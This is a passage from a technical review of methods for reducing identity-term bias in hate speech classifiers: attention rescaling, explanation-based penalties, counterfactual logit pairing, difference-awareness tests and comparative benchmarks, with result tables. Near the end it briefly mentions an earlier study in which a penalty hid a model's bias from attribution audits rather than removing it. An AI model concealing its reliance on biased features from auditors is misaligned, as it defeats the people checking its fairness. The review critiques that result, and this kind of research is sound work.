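A β below 1 spreads attention more evenly, and a β above 1 concentrates it. For each classifier, the researchers chose the β that made it fairest on validation data while reducing its AUC by less than 3%. They measured fairness as demographic parity, which is 1 minus the difference in how often the classifier flags template sentences before and after swapping the gender words. The table compares this rescaling with EAR. Positive changes mean the classifier became fairer.

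| Training data | Model | Best β | Change with rescaling | Change with EAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism tweets | BERT | 0.5 (wider) | +1.9% | −3.3% |
| | RoBERTa | 4 (narrower) | +0.9% | −0.2% |
| Wikipedia comments | BERT | 0.3 (wider) | +2.7% | −1.5% |
| | RoBERTa | 9 (narrower) | +2.3% | +0.3% |
| Jigsaw comments | BERT | 0.4 (wider) | +2.3% | −0.1% |
| | RoBERTa | 0.5 (wider) | +0.6% | −0.4% |

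Narrower attention was fairer in two of the six cases, so whether to widen or narrow attention depends on the model and the data. Zayed and colleagues suggest that wider attention helps when the nearby words are stereotyped, but can reduce fairness when the stereotyped words are elsewhere in the sentence. EAR reduced fairness in the first and third rows, and its other changes were within the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues also found mixed results for EAR in their 2025 comparison.

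Rescaling needs no retraining, but choosing β requires gendered test sentences, so it doesn't avoid lists entirely. Demographic parity also ignores accuracy, so a classifier that flagged nothing would get a perfect score. At β = 0, where every token attends equally to all the others, the classifiers became fairer but less accurate.

Another option is to train the model's attention to match human judgement. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, used the HateXplain dataset, where annotators had marked the words that justified their labels. They added a training penalty that grew with the squared difference between the model's attention and the annotators' marks. The match with human explanations rose from 0.13 for ordinary BERT to 0.54, on a scale from 0 to 1.

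The effects on fairness were mixed. The BNSP AUC rose from 0.757 to 0.835, so the model more reliably ranked hate against the groups above harmless posts about other subjects. But the subgroup AUC fell from 0.762 to 0.714, and the BPSN AUC, the measure closest to false flags on identity terms, rose only from 0.709 to 0.718. One possible reason is that the penalty applied only to offensive and hateful posts, so it didn't directly train the model on harmless mentions. *Weigh Your Own Words* (2023) adapts EAR to models that write replies to hate speech.

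### Finding biased words during training

A program can also build the list by tracking which words a classifier gets wrong. Cai, Wunder and colleagues (2022) call their version the misuse detector (MiD) in *Power of Explanations*. They fine-tuned BERT on Gab posts in three stages of 1,000 training steps each.

In the first stage, BERT trains normally while MiD regularly calculates each word's false positive proportion:

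FPP = harmless posts with the word that BERT flags / all posts with the word

MiD treats a word as suspect if its FPP repeatedly exceeds 0.65. It then calculates SOC attributions for the suspect words and keeps those that substantially raise the hate score. Checking only the suspect words saves a lot of computation, because they make up about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

The second stage adds a penalty for relying on the words that MiD found:

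L = L′ + λ Σ |ŷ − y| · φ(w)²

This is the SOC penalty with an added factor, |ŷ − y|, which is the gap between the prediction and the correct label. Cai and colleagues apply the penalty only to posts that BERT misclassifies, so BERT can keep using "Muslim" where it leads to the right answer. The third stage removes the penalty and continues training BERT.

MiD found 12 of the 25 terms on the list from Kennedy's group, including "muslim", "gay" and "black". It also found 20 words not on the list, such as "immigrant", "migrants" and "african". Others, including "nazi", "traitor" and "terrorist", are not identity terms in the usual sense, but a classifier that gives too much weight to "nazi" will flag discussions of history.

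The 13 terms MiD missed include "women", "transgender" and "homosexual". MiD can miss some of the words most in need of correction because the FPP formula counts a word's hateful posts in the denominator. If more than 35% of the posts with a word are hateful, the word's FPP cannot exceed 0.65, even if BERT wrongly flags every harmless post. The missed words still benefited indirectly, since their attributions fell by more than half when the penalty was applied to words with similar meanings.

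The next table shows errors on the test posts, calculated from the average accuracy and recall over ten runs.

| | Harmless posts wrongly flagged, of 2,491 | Hateful posts missed, of 264 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 224 | 108 |
| SOC penalty, fixed list | 246 | 117 |
| MiD, all three stages | 176 | 125 |

MiD made 48 fewer false flags than ordinary BERT but missed 17 more hateful posts, while the fixed list did worse on both measures. The study doesn't break these errors down by group, so it is unclear how many of the avoided false flags were on posts about, say, Muslims or gay people.

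### Judging each word in context

The word "gay" can appear in an insult or in a wedding announcement, so a classifier could decide what role each word plays before judging the whole post. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2021) added this step to BERT in *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors*, without using a list of terms or labels for individual words.

Their model first turns the names of the classes, such as "hateful", into vectors. It compares each token's vector with the class vectors and gives the token the "sense" of the most similar class:

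sᵢ = the class c with the highest cos(E(xᵢ), E(c))

E(xᵢ) is the vector of token i in its context, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The model adds the chosen class vector to the token's vector before it classifies the post. Two extra loss terms train the model to match the most common hateful sense to the post's label and to keep the number of different hateful senses small.

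The table shows accuracy on posts about some of the 15 groups in a dataset by Bertie Vidgen and colleagues.

| | Ordinary BERT | With word senses |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 41% | 59% |
| Gay men | 43% | 57% |
| Immigrants | 66% | 69% |
| Women | 73% | 71% |
| Hispanic people | 60% | 56% |
| South Asian people | 86% | 82% |
| Average over all 15 groups | 71% | 74% |
| All test posts | 78% | 77% |

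Accuracy rose for ten groups and fell for four. The lowest accuracy for any group rose from 41% to 56%, while overall accuracy fell by one point. On HateXplain, the average over six groups rose from 66% to 72%, with large gains for posts about African and Jewish people and small losses for posts about Muslims, gay people and women.

Some of these figures may rest on very few posts, because Shah and colleagues included any group with at least 25 posts in the test set. In a group of 25, each post accounts for 4 percentage points of accuracy. The study also doesn't separate false flags from missed hate, so the gain for Black women could mean that the model catches more abuse of them, flags fewer harmless posts about them, or both.

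### Using a text's subjectivity

Zhao and colleagues start from the idea that hateful comments about a group usually express feelings or opinions, while harmless ones are more often factual. They add an extra token to the end of each comment and fill its vector with a subjectivity score. BERT can attend to this token only if the comment contains one of the 25 listed identity terms.

They tried two ways of calculating the score. One uses TextBlob, a program that averages subjectivity ratings for individual words. The other compares the comment with the opening section of the Wikipedia article about the group, on the assumption that the article is objective:

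subjectivity = 1 − cos(comment, Wikipedia text)

By this measure, "women cannot drive" scores 0.40 and "children cannot drive" scores 0.29. The table shows the average number of test-set errors with the Wikipedia measure.

| | False flags, BERT | False flags, with subjectivity | Missed, BERT | Missed, with subjectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront | 34 | 36 | 57 | 54 |
| Sexism and racism tweets | 149 | 149 | 117 | 114 |
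| Near-random 2018 tweets | 227 | 134 | 78 | 101 |
| Wikipedia comments | 750 | 608 | 168 | 176 |

False flags fell sharply on the two larger datasets but not on the smaller ones. But the result for the 2018 tweets is hard to attribute to the subjectivity score. Only about 4% of those tweets contain a listed term, or roughly 180 in the test set, and the score is switched off for the rest. For the score to account for the 93 avoided false flags, more than half of these 180 tweets would have to be harmless ones that ordinary BERT had flagged. More likely, the classifier became less likely to flag tweets in general, which would also explain why it missed 23 additional toxic tweets.

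The idea has a weakness, because people often talk about their own group with feeling, and hostile claims can sound factual. TextBlob gave a score of 0 to a comment claiming that a race had achieved nothing, and the classifier missed it.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a version that needs no list, in which BERT can attend to the TextBlob score in every comment. Its F1 was about one point higher than ordinary BERT's on Stormfront, a gain well within the variation between runs, and slightly lower on the other three datasets.

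## Should a classifier treat every identity term alike?

A classifier should treat identity terms alike in harmless text, with few exceptions. Hostile text is harder, because a sentence can be an insult when it names one group and mean little when it names another. A classifier that has to score both versions equally must either miss the insult or flag the harmless version. Researchers have tried to find these sentences with a language model, and to separate legitimate uses of identity terms from unfair ones, but no method yet does this reliably.

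### The case for equal scores

Garg and colleagues, whose measure of score changes appeared earlier, also turned it into a requirement. A classifier f has counterfactual token fairness if, for every text x and every version x′ made by swapping listed identity terms,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest difference the developer will tolerate. The requirement protects each post individually, whereas equal error rates protect groups only on average.

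To train a classifier to meet the requirement, Garg's group used counterfactual logit pairing, which adds a penalty for unequal scores to the classification loss L′:

L = L′ + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

The logit g(x) is the classifier's output before it becomes a probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For each training comment, the program draws one swapped version at random. The ordinary classifier scores "Some people are gay" at 98% and "Some people are straight" at 2%, which correspond to logits of 3.89 and −3.89, a difference of 7.78. With λ = 1, the penalty on this pair is 7.78, about twice the classification loss for the first sentence, −ln(0.02) = 3.91. If both sentences scored 14%, the penalty would be zero and the classification loss for the first sentence would fall to 0.15.

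That is roughly what happened. With λ = 5, both sentences scored 14%. So did "Some people are Christian", although "Christian" was not among the 35 terms used in training. Training on swapped copies of comments left the first sentence at 82%. The table gives average differences between identity terms, in percentage points, for convolutional networks trained on Wikipedia comments and tested on another forum.

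| | Score change in harmless comments, training terms | Score change, other terms | Difference in harmless comments judged correctly | Difference in toxic comments caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.0 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| Swapped copies | 12.7 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.05 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.7 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 11.2 |

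The weakest penalty improved all four measures. The stronger penalties almost eliminated score changes for the training terms and made false flags more equal, but they made protection from toxic comments less equal and did little for terms outside the training list.

There is good reason to require equal scores for harmless comments that differ only in the identity group they mention. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues replaced the Islamic terms in 200 harmless comments about Islam with Christian ones. Three of the researchers rated the rewritten comments and judged that all of them should keep their original labels. When a language model rewrote the comments more freely, the raters judged that 96% should keep their labels. The researchers had excluded toxic comments because many contained a slur that was the only thing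 making them toxic, and replacing it would have changed the label.

Comparing groups with each other misses any bias they share, and the same study gives a possible example. Replacing Islamic terms with Christian ones lowered Perspective's toxicity score by an average of 8 percentage points, while deleting the Islamic terms lowered it by 17. These averages cover somewhat different comments because Fryer and colleagues excluded failed rewrites, but the gap suggests that the classifier may score all talk of religion too high. A moderator who asks only for equal scores would have to accept the resulting false flags as long as they affected every religion equally.

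### Sentences that are worse about one group

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that an offensive statement does more harm if it reinforces a stereotype about a marginalised group. One of their examples is "We shouldn't lower our standards just to hire more women", which implies that women are less qualified. With "men" in place of "women", the sentence carries no familiar stereotype and sounds merely odd.

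Greater harm doesn't always call for a different decision. A platform that removes only hate speech might leave both sentences up, and one with strict rules against demeaning remarks might remove both. Equal scores become a problem when the rules forbid one sentence and allow the other. Suppose a forum forbids only the "women" version and has 95 posts with it and 5 with the "men" version. A classifier that scores them equally can flag all 100, with 5 false flags, or none, with 95 misses. Flagging them all makes far fewer errors, but moderators then have to tell five users that their posts broke a rule that doesn't cover them.

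The penalty made the classifier miss more toxic comments. Garg's group compared the λ = 5 classifier with the ordinary one on toxic comments that contained identity terms. The λ = 5 classifier missed 83 that the ordinary one had caught and caught 20 that the ordinary one had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had a swapped version that deserved a different label. The other 56 misses are harder to justify, because the researcher judged that equal treatment was right for those comments. The classifier probably missed them because it had lost a clue that had been pushing their scores above the threshold.

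Applying the penalty only to harmless comments can also make a classifier distinguish less between groups in toxic ones. When Garg's group tried this with λ = 1, the average score change after a swap in toxic comments fell from 24.1 points to 2.9. The training had made the network's internal vectors for different identity terms nearly alike, and the network uses the same vectors whether a comment is friendly or hostile. A developer therefore can't assume that a penalty applied only to harmless comments won't affect how the classifier scores toxic ones.

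Large language models can also fail to distinguish between groups. Wang, Phan and colleagues built a test from 1,000 pairs of offensive phrases, each pairing a phrase about a stereotyped group with one about a dominant group, and asked which was more harmful. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to ten models. The table shows how often three of the newest chose the phrase about the stereotyped group. Random guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%.

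| | Asked directly | Asked again and told to be unbiased | Asked first whether group membership matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.1% | 8.9% | 43.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 49.7% | 26.0% | 78.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13.1% | 50.5% | 64.6% |

Telling the models to be unbiased made two of the three more likely to call the phrases equally harmful or choose the other one. Wang, Phan and colleagues had found the same tendency in older models. Asking first whether group membership matters helped all three, though GLM-5.1 answered yes for every question in the set, including 1,000 where the correct answer was no.

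The test has no pairs in which both versions are equally hateful, because the pairs that deserve equal treatment are all neutral passages from another source. A model that always rated hostility towards the marginalised group as worse would therefore get a perfect score, even if it allowed "I hate men" but flagged "I hate women". A moderator who accepts unequal treatment needs a way to prevent this, or some groups will lose protection from plain abuse.

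### Letting a language model choose the pairs

One answer is to equalise scores only when the swapped sentence still makes sense. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals*, left this decision to GPT-2, an early text-generating model. GPT-2 estimates how likely each word is after the words before it, and adding up the logarithms gives the log-likelihood of the whole sentence:

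log P(x) = Σ log P(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The method keeps a swapped version x′ only if P(x′) ≥ P(x), then uses logit pairing to train the classifier to score x and x′ similarly. It assumes that a stereotype makes a sentence more likely when the sentence names the stereotyped group. If replacing "Muslim" with another term makes a sentence about terrorism less likely, the method discards that pair, and the classifier may score the two versions differently.

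Whether this rule exempts a pair of sentences depends on which one was the original post. Suppose the sentence about hiring standards has a log-likelihood of −38 with "women" and −40 with "men". If the training post is about women, the swap to "men" is less likely, so the method drops the pair. If the post is about men, the swap to "women" is more likely, so the method keeps the pair and pulls the classifier's two scores together.

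A more serious problem is that likelihood also reflects associations that aren't hostile. "Muslims" is a likely word in a sentence about fasting during Ramadan, and most other identity terms are not. The method would drop nearly all the swaps for that sentence, so the penalty would do little to correct a false flag on it. People describing the customs of their own group would therefore get weaker protection.

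To test how well GPT-2 recognises which group a sentence is about, researchers used it to compare about two million Gab posts, each mentioning one of 77 identity terms, with 64 versions of the same post that swapped in a different term. GPT-2 rated the original as the most likely version in 2.9% of posts, about twice the rate expected by chance (1 in 65). When the original came second, the top version named a group of the same type, such as another race or religion, in 86% of cases.

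People's judgments matched GPT-2's rankings to some extent in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021). Three of the researchers read 500 posts with the original term blanked out. GPT-2 had ranked that term first in every post, and the researchers picked it from four options 75% of the time. In a second test, they chose which of two swaps better preserved a post's hatefulness and likelihood, and matched GPT-2's choice 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Agreement was much weaker in this second test, which is closer to what the method has to do.

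In the 2021 experiments, researchers fine-tuned BERT on about 27,500 posts from Gab and 10,900 from Stormfront. They then measured the false positive rate for each term on *New York Times* texts and calculated the standard deviation across terms. A lower standard deviation means the false positive rates were more even.

| | Gab, F1 | Gab, spread of false flags | Stormfront, F1 | Stormfront, spread of false flags |
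|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 73.3 | 6.6 | 78.5 | 11.5 |
| Terms masked | 71.2 | 2.5 | 70.9 | 8.3 |
| Pairing with every swap, non-hateful posts only | 70.0 | 7.7 | 77.6 | 5.0 |
| Pairing with random words | 66.5 | 2.7 | 80.6 | 1.6 |
| Pairing with likely swaps only | 73.3 | 2.4 | 82.0 | 2.0 |

Pairing with likely swaps had the highest F1 on both datasets and made false flags much more even across terms. The fourth row shows the results of replacing identity terms with random words instead. On Stormfront, this worked nearly as well as choosing swaps by likelihood, so much of the gain there may come from the penalty itself. On Gab, random words lowered F1 by almost seven points, which is better evidence for the method. However, protection from hate remained very uneven, as the share of hateful posts caught had a standard deviation across terms of about 40 points on both datasets,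 before and after debiasing.

None of these columns shows whether the classifier learned to treat stereotypes differently, which was the method's purpose. The 2020 study tested this on Stormfront with an older type of network. The researchers expected that swapping the group in stereotypical sentences would still change the score a lot, but the average change fell from 0.50 to 0.04, the same as for template sentences where the group shouldn't matter. They suggested that stereotypical sentences are often not hateful. That is a fair point about the test, but the method's main claim still lacks evidence.

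In 2021 the researchers used the same collection of stereotypes but counted smaller changes as fairer. The size of those changes is also unclear, because the appendix describes them as cosine similarities, which can't exceed 1, but some of the published values are above 2. A moderator who adopts the method may get more evenly distributed false flags, but has no good reason to expect it to preserve the distinction between "hire more women" and "hire more men".

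### Sorting the words instead of the sentences

Ramponi and Tonelli classed slurs, swear words and words like "kill" as authentic, because these can properly count as evidence of hate. They classed the 40 neutral identity terms and unrelated tokens such as "illegal" as spurious, because these predict hate only because of how the data was created.

They removed or masked each kind of spurious token in the training posts, but left the authentic tokens and the test posts unchanged. The next table averages the results over four platforms. "Same platform" means that the training and test posts came from one site. "False flags" means the share of harmless posts with identity terms that BERT flagged.

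| | Same platform, F1 | Same platform, false flags | Other platforms, F1 | Other platforms, false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 73.6 | 17.4% | 64.0 | 23.6% |
| Identity terms removed | 72.0 | 13.3% | 62.6 | 17.2% |
| Identity terms masked | 72.3 | 9.1% | 62.0 | 11.8% |
| Unrelated tokens removed | 72.7 | 18.0% | 63.9 | 25.6% |
| Unrelated tokens masked | 72.8 | 16.5% | 63.9 | 23.2% |

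Masking the identity terms halved the false flags on both familiar and unfamiliar platforms and lowered F1 by one to two points. Suppressing the unrelated tokens had almost no effect, even on other platforms, where the researchers had expected it to help most. Masking probably worked better than removal because BERT learned to associate hate with a placeholder that never appears in the test posts, and so learned nothing directly about the word "Muslim" during fine-tuning.

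Such a list treats a word the same way in every sentence. It marks "women" as spurious both in a post about a women's choir and in the post about hiring standards, where the word determines whether the post is hateful. "Illegal" is an ordinary word in posts about parking but is also common in attacks on immigrants. The lower F1 suggests that masking identity terms makes BERT miss more hate, but Ramponi and Tonelli don't report misses by group. A moderator who accepts their division gets the clearest reduction in false flags of any method in this section, but also misses an unknown number of posts whose hostility depends on the group mentioned.

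### Is the identity term enough to trigger a flag?

The dispute becomes easier to settle once we separate two ways in which a word can matter. In "I hate women", the word "women" ought to matter a great deal, since "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. But "women" alone should never be enough for a flag. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, measure the two separately:

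necessity of w = how often the flag disappears when w is replaced

sufficiency of w = how often the flag remains when w stays and other words are replaced

A version of GPT-2 trained only on harmless posts writes the replacements. To test necessity, it might change "I hate women" to "I hate surprises". To test sufficiency, it keeps "women" and writes new words around it. The method generates about 100 altered versions for each word and gives more weight to those that isolate the word's effect. A good hate speech classifier should give identity terms high necessity and low sufficiency.

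Balkır and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on three datasets, labelled for either hate or abuse more broadly, and calculated the scores on explicitly hateful sentences from HateCheck. They then compared the sufficiency scores with how often each classifier wrongly flagged neutral or positive sentences, using 45 for each group.

| Training data and label | Sufficiency of "women" | Harmless, about women, flagged | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | Harmless, about Muslims, flagged |
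|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 tweets, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| 2018 tweets, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| 2017 tweets, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| 2017 tweets, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Reddit posts, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Reddit posts, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

Sufficiency and the false positive rate have a correlation of about 0.95 across the twelve pairs of figures. This is not very surprising, because measuring sufficiency by putting "Muslims" into harmless text and counting flags is close to a false positive test. Sufficiency is still useful where nobody has written a set of harmless test sentences.

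Necessity scores reveal a different fault. The classifier trained on the 2018 abuse labels had the lowest necessity for both groups, 0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims". It flagged 72% of abusive sentences about individuals, which is appropriate for an abuse detector, but also 37% of complaints about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". The classifier trained on Reddit hate labels had a necessity of at least 0.96 for both groups and flagged no sentences of either kind. High necessity doesn't rule out false flags, though, because this classifier still flagged most harmless sentences about Muslims.

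A single attribution score can hide this distinction. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, gave "Muslims" an average score of 0.39 in one abuse classifier and 0.37 in another, although the first flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims and the second 22%. The same ambiguity may help explain the drawback of the occlusion penalty that Kennedy and colleagues tested. Occlusion changes only the identity term, so it measures something close to necessity. Penalising the occlusion score makes the classifier rely less on the term, even where a sentence is hateful only because of it.

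A classifier can give "I hate women" and "I hate Muslims" equal scores and still show high necessity for the identity terms, provided that it scores "I hate oranges" low. But high necessity restricts which terms belong on the list of those to be scored equally. The 77 terms that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used include "communist", "republican" and "bourgeois". HateCheck labels hostility towards political and professional groups as non-hateful, because its definition of hate speech doesn't count them as protected groups. A moderator who accepts that definition but equalises scores over all 77 terms must either flag attacks on communists as hate speech or let through the same attacks on Muslims.

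## Which debiasing methods hold up when they are compared?

When researchers test established debiasing methods on the same data, none reliably narrows the gaps in error rates between groups. Training on copies of posts with the group name swapped makes a classifier score sentences alike when they differ only in the group named, but it often widens other gaps. Penalties on identity terms did better in the broadest comparison, where researchers chose the strength of each penalty partly for fairness. Removing bias from word vectors has done little to make classifiers' decisions fairer.

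Many studies can't contribute to such comparisons because they don't measure fairness fully. Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy reviewed 56 studies of hate speech detection from 2017 to 2025, and only 35.7% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, according to Vergani's *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (2026). Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to report one as earlier studies.

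### Six established methods on the same data

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on Civil Comments and on Jigsaw, a dataset from a 2019 competition, and prompted three large language models with the same comments. They looked at bias by race (Black and white people), gender (women and men) and religion (Christians, Muslims and Jews). They left out comments containing slurs, because a slur can be proper evidence of toxicity. Within each category, every group had the same number of test comments. In Civil Comments, this was 2,000 for each race or gender and 1,000 for each religion.

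The comparison covered six methods for BERT and RoBERTa. One adds copies of comments with the identity terms swapped, and another, EAR, rewards the model for spreading its attention over more words. Two balance the training data, one by group alone and the other by group and label. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and causal debiasing looks for features that predict the label regardless of which group a comment names. The table shows the results for race in BERT on Civil Comments, with gaps and score changes in percentage points.

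| | Accuracy | Score change when the group is swapped | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.4% | 3.17 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Balanced by group | 79.3% | 3.79 | 0.3 | 10.5 |
| Balanced by group and label | 78.0% | 4.43 | 2.4 | 10.6 |
| Swapped copies | 76.8% | 0.50 | 5.9 | 18.5 |
| Dropout | 78.5% | 3.43 | 0.8 | 10.8 |
| EAR | 79.2% | 2.95 | 1.0 | 11.7 |
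| Causal debiasing | 78.8% | 3.83 | 3.9 | 8.0 |

No method improved all three measures of bias. Swapped copies made the score change much smaller but widened the gaps in error rates, which is the trade-off described earlier. Only causal debiasing narrowed the false negative gap, but it widened the false positive gap.

The smaller differences may be noise. In another experiment, which averaged three training runs, ordinary BERT had a false negative gap of 8.9 points instead of 10.0 and a false positive gap of 1.0 instead of 0.5. The drawback of swapped copies is better established. They widened the false positive gap between comments about Black and white people in all eight cases, which covered two models (BERT and RoBERTa), two kinds of training (on one kind of bias or on all three) and two datasets. Swapped copies worked better for religion. In BERT trained on religion alone, they narrowed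 every gap on Civil Comments and lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points.

The published results cover 24 cases across the three kinds of bias. The next table shows how many each method improved compared with ordinary training.

| | Smaller score change | Narrower false positive gap | Narrower false negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped copies | 24 | 11 | 7 |
| Balanced by group and label | 16 | 15 | 7 |
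| Dropout | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Causal debiasing | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Balanced by group | 10 | 14 | 9 |
| EAR | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| **Total, of 144** | **82** | **74** | **61** |

A method with no effect would narrow a gap about half the time by chance, and the totals for error rates are close to that. The count slightly understates the methods' success because a few of the gaps were already almost zero, and it ignores the size of each change. Even so, it gives developers little reason to expect any of the six methods to equalise error rates on a new dataset.

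Prompting the language models not to rely on stereotypes or biases worked more consistently. It reduced the score change for all three models, all three kinds of bias and both datasets, but it didn't improve every error rate. On Civil Comments, the gap in missed toxic comments between women and men rose from 3.7 to 5.2 points for Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba.

### Penalties tuned for fairness

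Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers with penalties like the one Kennedy's group introduced, which discourage a model from relying on listed identity terms. They measured that reliance in several ways, including attention, occlusion and gradients, which show how strongly the output responds to small changes in a word's vector. For each penalty they tried five strengths and kept the one with the best balance between accuracy and fairness on validation data:

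balance = 2A(100 − U) / (A + 100 − U)

A is accuracy in percent and U is the chosen measure of unfairness in percentage points. This is a harmonic mean, so a model needs both high accuracy and low unfairness to get a high value.

The choice of measure can change which model ranks first. When BERT was tested for racial bias, ordinary training gave an accuracy of 79.0% and a false negative gap of 8.9 points, which combine into a balance score of 84.6. Training with one penalty gave 78.0% and 2.1 points, for a balance score of 86.8. A developer who looked only at accuracy would pick the ordinary model, while one who used the balance score would pick the penalized model, which misses toxic comments about the two groups almost equally often.

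Most of the penalties narrowed the false negative gap for race, gender and religion, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. The results were similar for RoBERTa and on the Jigsaw data. For religion, the gaps in accuracy and false positives also narrowed. The penalties on attention and on the gradient multiplied by the word's vector gave the best results overall.

False positives for race were harder to equalise. The researchers report exact figures for a penalty based on integrated gradients, which adds up a word's gradients as the text changes from blank to its actual form. They tried two versions of the penalty, which differ in how they combine the numbers in each word's vector. The table gives average gaps and score changes in percentage points.

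| | Ordinary BERT | Penalty, L1 version | Penalty, L2 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative gap | 8.9 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| False positive gap | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Score change when the group is swapped | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Some of the published figures may be copying errors, because two different measures have the same value in each version. But both versions suggest that detection of toxic comments became fairer and treatment of harmless ones became less equal.

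The comparison also favours the penalties in two ways. The researchers chose a separate model for each measure, so the model with the narrowest false negative gap may not be the one with the smallest score change, and a platform can use only one model. They do not describe a similar search for the best settings of the six established methods.

These penalties reduced bias, whereas the similar one tested by Dimanov's group mostly hid it. Wang and colleagues credit their tuning, since Dimanov's group had tuned for accuracy alone. That is plausible because a penalty that changes a model's decisions may give the same accuracy as one that only hides the model's reliance on a word, but a fairness measure can distinguish them. However, Wang's group didn't rerun its own experiment with tuning for accuracy alone, and the results might also differ because the earlier study used tables of personal data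 and set out to conceal bias.

As mentioned earlier, models' gaps in error rates between groups on validation data predicted their gaps on the test set no better than chance. This counts against tuning as the explanation for the narrower false negative gaps. If the same is true of models that differ only in the strength of the penalty, tuning on those gaps would be close to picking a strength at random, and the improvement would come mainly from the penalty itself. Tuning is a better explanation for the smaller score changes, which validation data did predict well.

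For gender, the researchers penalised reliance on just five pronouns and then measured bias with 222 words per gender. This reduced bias only slightly less than penalising reliance on the full list of terms. A short list may not work as well for ethnic groups or religions, because no small set of words covers them in the way that a few pronouns cover a large share of comments about men and women.

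Combining a penalty with changes to the training data reduced the score change further. For race, swapped copies alone left a change of about 0.55 points and one gradient penalty alone left 1.47, while the two together left 0.001. Using balanced data instead of swapped copies with the penalty left 0.000. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers don't report accuracy or error rates for the combinations, and a classifier that gave every comment the same score would also show a change of 0.000.

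### Can attributions reveal biased decisions?

Attribution scores can also help find bias in a finished classifier. Wang and colleagues tested whether identity terms with high attribution also tend to show large changes in the classifier's score when the group is swapped. For race in BERT, the correlation was 0.66 for the size of the occlusion score, 0.62 for attention and 0.21 for a version of SHAP. For Qwen3-4B, the highest correlation was only 0.32, from gradients.

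Occlusion probably does well because it resembles the test. Both replace a word such as "Muslim" and measure how much the output changes, but occlusion uses a blank where the test uses "Christian". Methods that ignored whether a word raised or lowered the score generally did better than those that took the direction into account.

Even a modest correlation can be useful for choosing which decisions to check. The researchers split 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's decisions about race in half by gradient score. Swapping the group changed the decisions by an average of 5.02 points in the high-gradient half and 0.09 points in the other half. Asking a language model to find the biased decisions worked less well. Qwen3-4B labeled only 86 of its own 4,000 decisions as biased, and swapping affected those less than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, flagged 399 decisions, which changed by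 an average of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the others.

Attributions were a poor guide to which model is fairest. The researchers ranked ordinary and debiased models by their average attribution for identity terms, but no attribution method matched the simpler approach of swapping groups in 200 to 500 validation comments and measuring the change. Debiasing can alter attributions, so the same value may mean different things in two models. Developers have no good reason to use attributions to choose between models, since calculating them often takes more computing than swapping words.

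The last test used models already trained with a penalty. Most gradient methods were still as reliable as occlusion, and attention did worst if the penalty had also been applied to attention. Integrated gradients got worse after training with a gradient-based penalty. Dimanov's group had looked only at whether attributions became small. Wang's results show that attributions can shrink and still be largest where the bias is greatest, so an auditor should compare a model's decisions with each other instead of looking for a low average attribution.

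### Which source of bias is worth removing?

Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, compared debiasing methods that act at different stages. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on about 160,000 Jigsaw comments and measured each model's gaps by gender, race and religion.

The SentDebias method finds and removes the directions in which the vectors of sentences about different groups differ. The researchers applied it before fine-tuning in one experiment and after it in another. They also tried adding altered copies of toxic comments until the share of toxic comments was similar for every group, adding copies with the groups swapped so that the groups appeared in the same sentences, and doing both. The table shows how many of the nine combinations they counted as fairer on every measure.

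| | Fairer combinations, of nine | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 0.83–0.85 |
| SentDebias after fine-tuning | 5 | about 0.5 |
| Equal toxic shares | 2 | 0.82–0.84 |
| Swapped copies | 7 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Equal toxic shares and swapped copies | 5 | 0.80–0.83 |

Applying SentDebias after fine-tuning reduced many of the fairness gaps to zero, but it also lowered the AUC to 0.5, so the classifier could no longer tell toxic comments from harmless ones. Applying it before fine-tuning preserved the AUC but mostly failed to make the classifier fairer.

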